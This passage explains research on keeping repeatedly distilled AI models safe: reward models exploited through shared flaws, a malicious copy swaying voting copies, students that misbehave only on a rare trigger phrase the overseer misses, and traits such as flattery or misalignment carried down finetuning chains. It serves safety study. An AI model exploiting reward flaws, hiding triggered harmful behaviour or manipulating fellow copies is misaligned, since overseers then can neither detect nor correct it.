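There is some evidence that similar models share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) combined several reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models in some groups were pretrained with different random seeds, while those in other groups differed only in the seed used for later training. Combining the scores didn't stop the language model from exploiting flaws shared by every reward model in a group. Copies of a single network would share even more flaws.

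Voting can also make a bad answer more likely. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on a particular question, a vote of three independent copies is wrong 65% of the time. Christiano therefore proposes a separate safeguard, *security amplification*, in which each copy sees only a small piece of the input. He hopes that simple inputs will rarely trigger harmful behaviour.

The good copies must also be able to agree. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, three copies will usually propose three different answers. Unless the copies can recognise good answers, voting never gets the error rate below 1%. On long tasks, three good copies may have three different plans, and after the first step only one of them may be able to continue. A malicious copy that is much cleverer than the others might also persuade them to make a bad choice.

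### Rare failures that the overseer misses

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* notes that training a student to behave acceptably gives only an average-case guarantee, which leaves room for rare, harmful behaviour. If a student misbehaves only when it sees one unusual phrase, the overseer may miss this and still have an excellent record. The student then becomes part of the next overseer, and the argument that each generation is safe because the last one was no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues can accept some mistakes in a low-stakes setting, but a single mistake could be disastrous when the stakes are high.

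Christiano proposes making the search for such failures a large part of the overseer's job, perhaps half of it. An overseer that is good at this on average would probably find them, even if its own behaviour is sometimes poor. Critics object that the overseer might be good at finding failures in almost every student except the one it has to check. Christiano replies that the overseer keeps working on the current student, so missing that student's failures would lower its average. Developers could also freeze a student that seems safe and search for failures for much longer before using it.

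Christiano has suggested three ways to improve the worst case. One is *adversarial training*, in which an adversary looks for inputs that make the student misbehave, and the student trains on them. But some failures may be extremely hard to find. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a day of searching finds 16, and searching a thousand times longer finds only about ten more.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes Redwood Research's test of this approach. People used a software tool to find failures in a classifier that filters out story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and the researchers then trained the classifier on those failures. In an update to their summary, which BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training* reproduces, the researchers call the summary's tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

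*Verification* would prove that no input leads to harm. It requires a precise definition of harm, for which Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer. A proof could then extend the slow model's reliability to a fast student, as the proofs for MPC do for much smaller networks. One critic doubts that verification could work with an overseer that is slow to consult, but Christiano expects the overseer to need only somewhat more computation than the student.

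The third approach is *transparency*, which means looking inside the network. Christiano argues that a network can become skilled at doing harm only by using that skill during training, so developers may be able to see traces of it there. But if they train away every problem they can see, the remaining problems may be the ones they can't see. Christiano considers all three approaches very difficult but sees no decisive reason they must fail.

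### Theoretical models of many generations

Two theoretical papers from August and October 2026 ask what repeated distillation does to a model's refusals. Both assume that every request is either ordinary or hazardous and that the model either answers or refuses. Reliability R is the share of ordinary requests it answers, and safety S is the share of hazardous requests it refuses. The ability to tell the two kinds apart is

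K = ln(R / (1 − R)) + ln(S / (1 − S)).

If K is 3.47, for example, a model that answers 95% of ordinary requests refuses only 63% of hazardous ones. A more cautious version could answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones. When K is zero, the model is equally likely to refuse either kind of request.

In the October paper, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, consider students that get smaller with each generation. Before distillation, a student has the same tendencies as its teacher, but weaker by a share α. Distillation then pulls its responses towards the teacher's with a strength γ. The tendencies die out over many generations if α is above

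tanh γ / (1 + tanh γ),

which is always less than one half. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 42%.

Suppose the first teacher is 85% reliable and 85% safe. If each student loses half of its teacher's tendencies, both figures fall only to 84% in the first generation, but they keep falling towards 50%, which is chance. If each student loses 20%, both figures rise to 88% in the first generation and eventually level off at 99.99%.

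Repeated copying can make a model almost perfect because the student inherits a tendency and the teacher's responses then reinforce it, making the more common response even more common. As with voting, this effect can also make a model worse. If the first teacher answers most ordinary requests but refuses fewer than half of the hazardous ones, the final student answers nearly all hazardous requests.

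The model also treats all hazardous requests alike. A real teacher might refuse 90% of them but always help with one kind of attack. Repeating distillation would presumably preserve that weakness, even as the overall refusal rate improved.

If every generation instead starts from the same untrained student, the first teacher's influence fades completely, and the outcome depends on the student's starting tendencies and on γ. A student that starts with 80% reliability and safety can never settle above 94%, however good the first teacher was. Stronger distillation gets it closer to 94% but takes more generations.

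The August paper, *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (Du, Yi and colleagues, 2026), assumes that distillation pulls only weakly, that each student loses a fixed share of K, and that all students start with the same overall tendency to refuse. If the students start with no preference for answering or refusing, K disappears when the share lost is larger than γ. This agrees with the October formula when γ is small. If they start with a strong preference, then in some cases K can survive only if the first teacher's K is high enough. With a preference this strong, a student that couldn't tell the two kinds of request apart would give the same response to more than about 79% of them.

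Neither group tested its predictions on a chain of students. They checked only whether K stays constant when a single model becomes more or less willing to refuse. Du and colleagues used 12 data points from an earlier experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where K stayed between 3.2 and 3.8. Yi and colleagues added a system that answers questions about medical consent, for which K varied more, from 3.4 to 5.2.

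A third theory concerns models that learn from their own judgements. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, repeated rounds can make up for a poor start that would make a single round fail. But the theorem is about how confident the model becomes in the answer it already rates highest. If that answer is wrong, more rounds could make the model more confident in it.

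### Chains of real models

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained chains of language models, each on text from the one before. They gave the first model a trait, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or misalignment, and had another model score the trait's strength from 1 to 100. In most experiments, each new model started from the same original network. This setup is repeated distillation without the amplification step.

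The traits usually stayed about the same or faded. In experiments where the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth also depended on small details. One model became more superstitious over successive rounds when its first training set had 24 examples, but with 26 examples the trait had almost vanished by the sixth round. When traits grew, the models usually became less coherent, and one ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

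Traits grew much more reliably when each model continued from its predecessor's weights. Roe and colleagues trained these models to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's, so each round pushed them further from the original. In some runs the trait became extreme. Restarting from the original network each time mostly prevented this, which is a good reason to start each student afresh.

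Starting afresh doesn't remove a trait that the training text still carries, though. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds. The scores also measure typical answers, so they could miss rare, dangerous ones.
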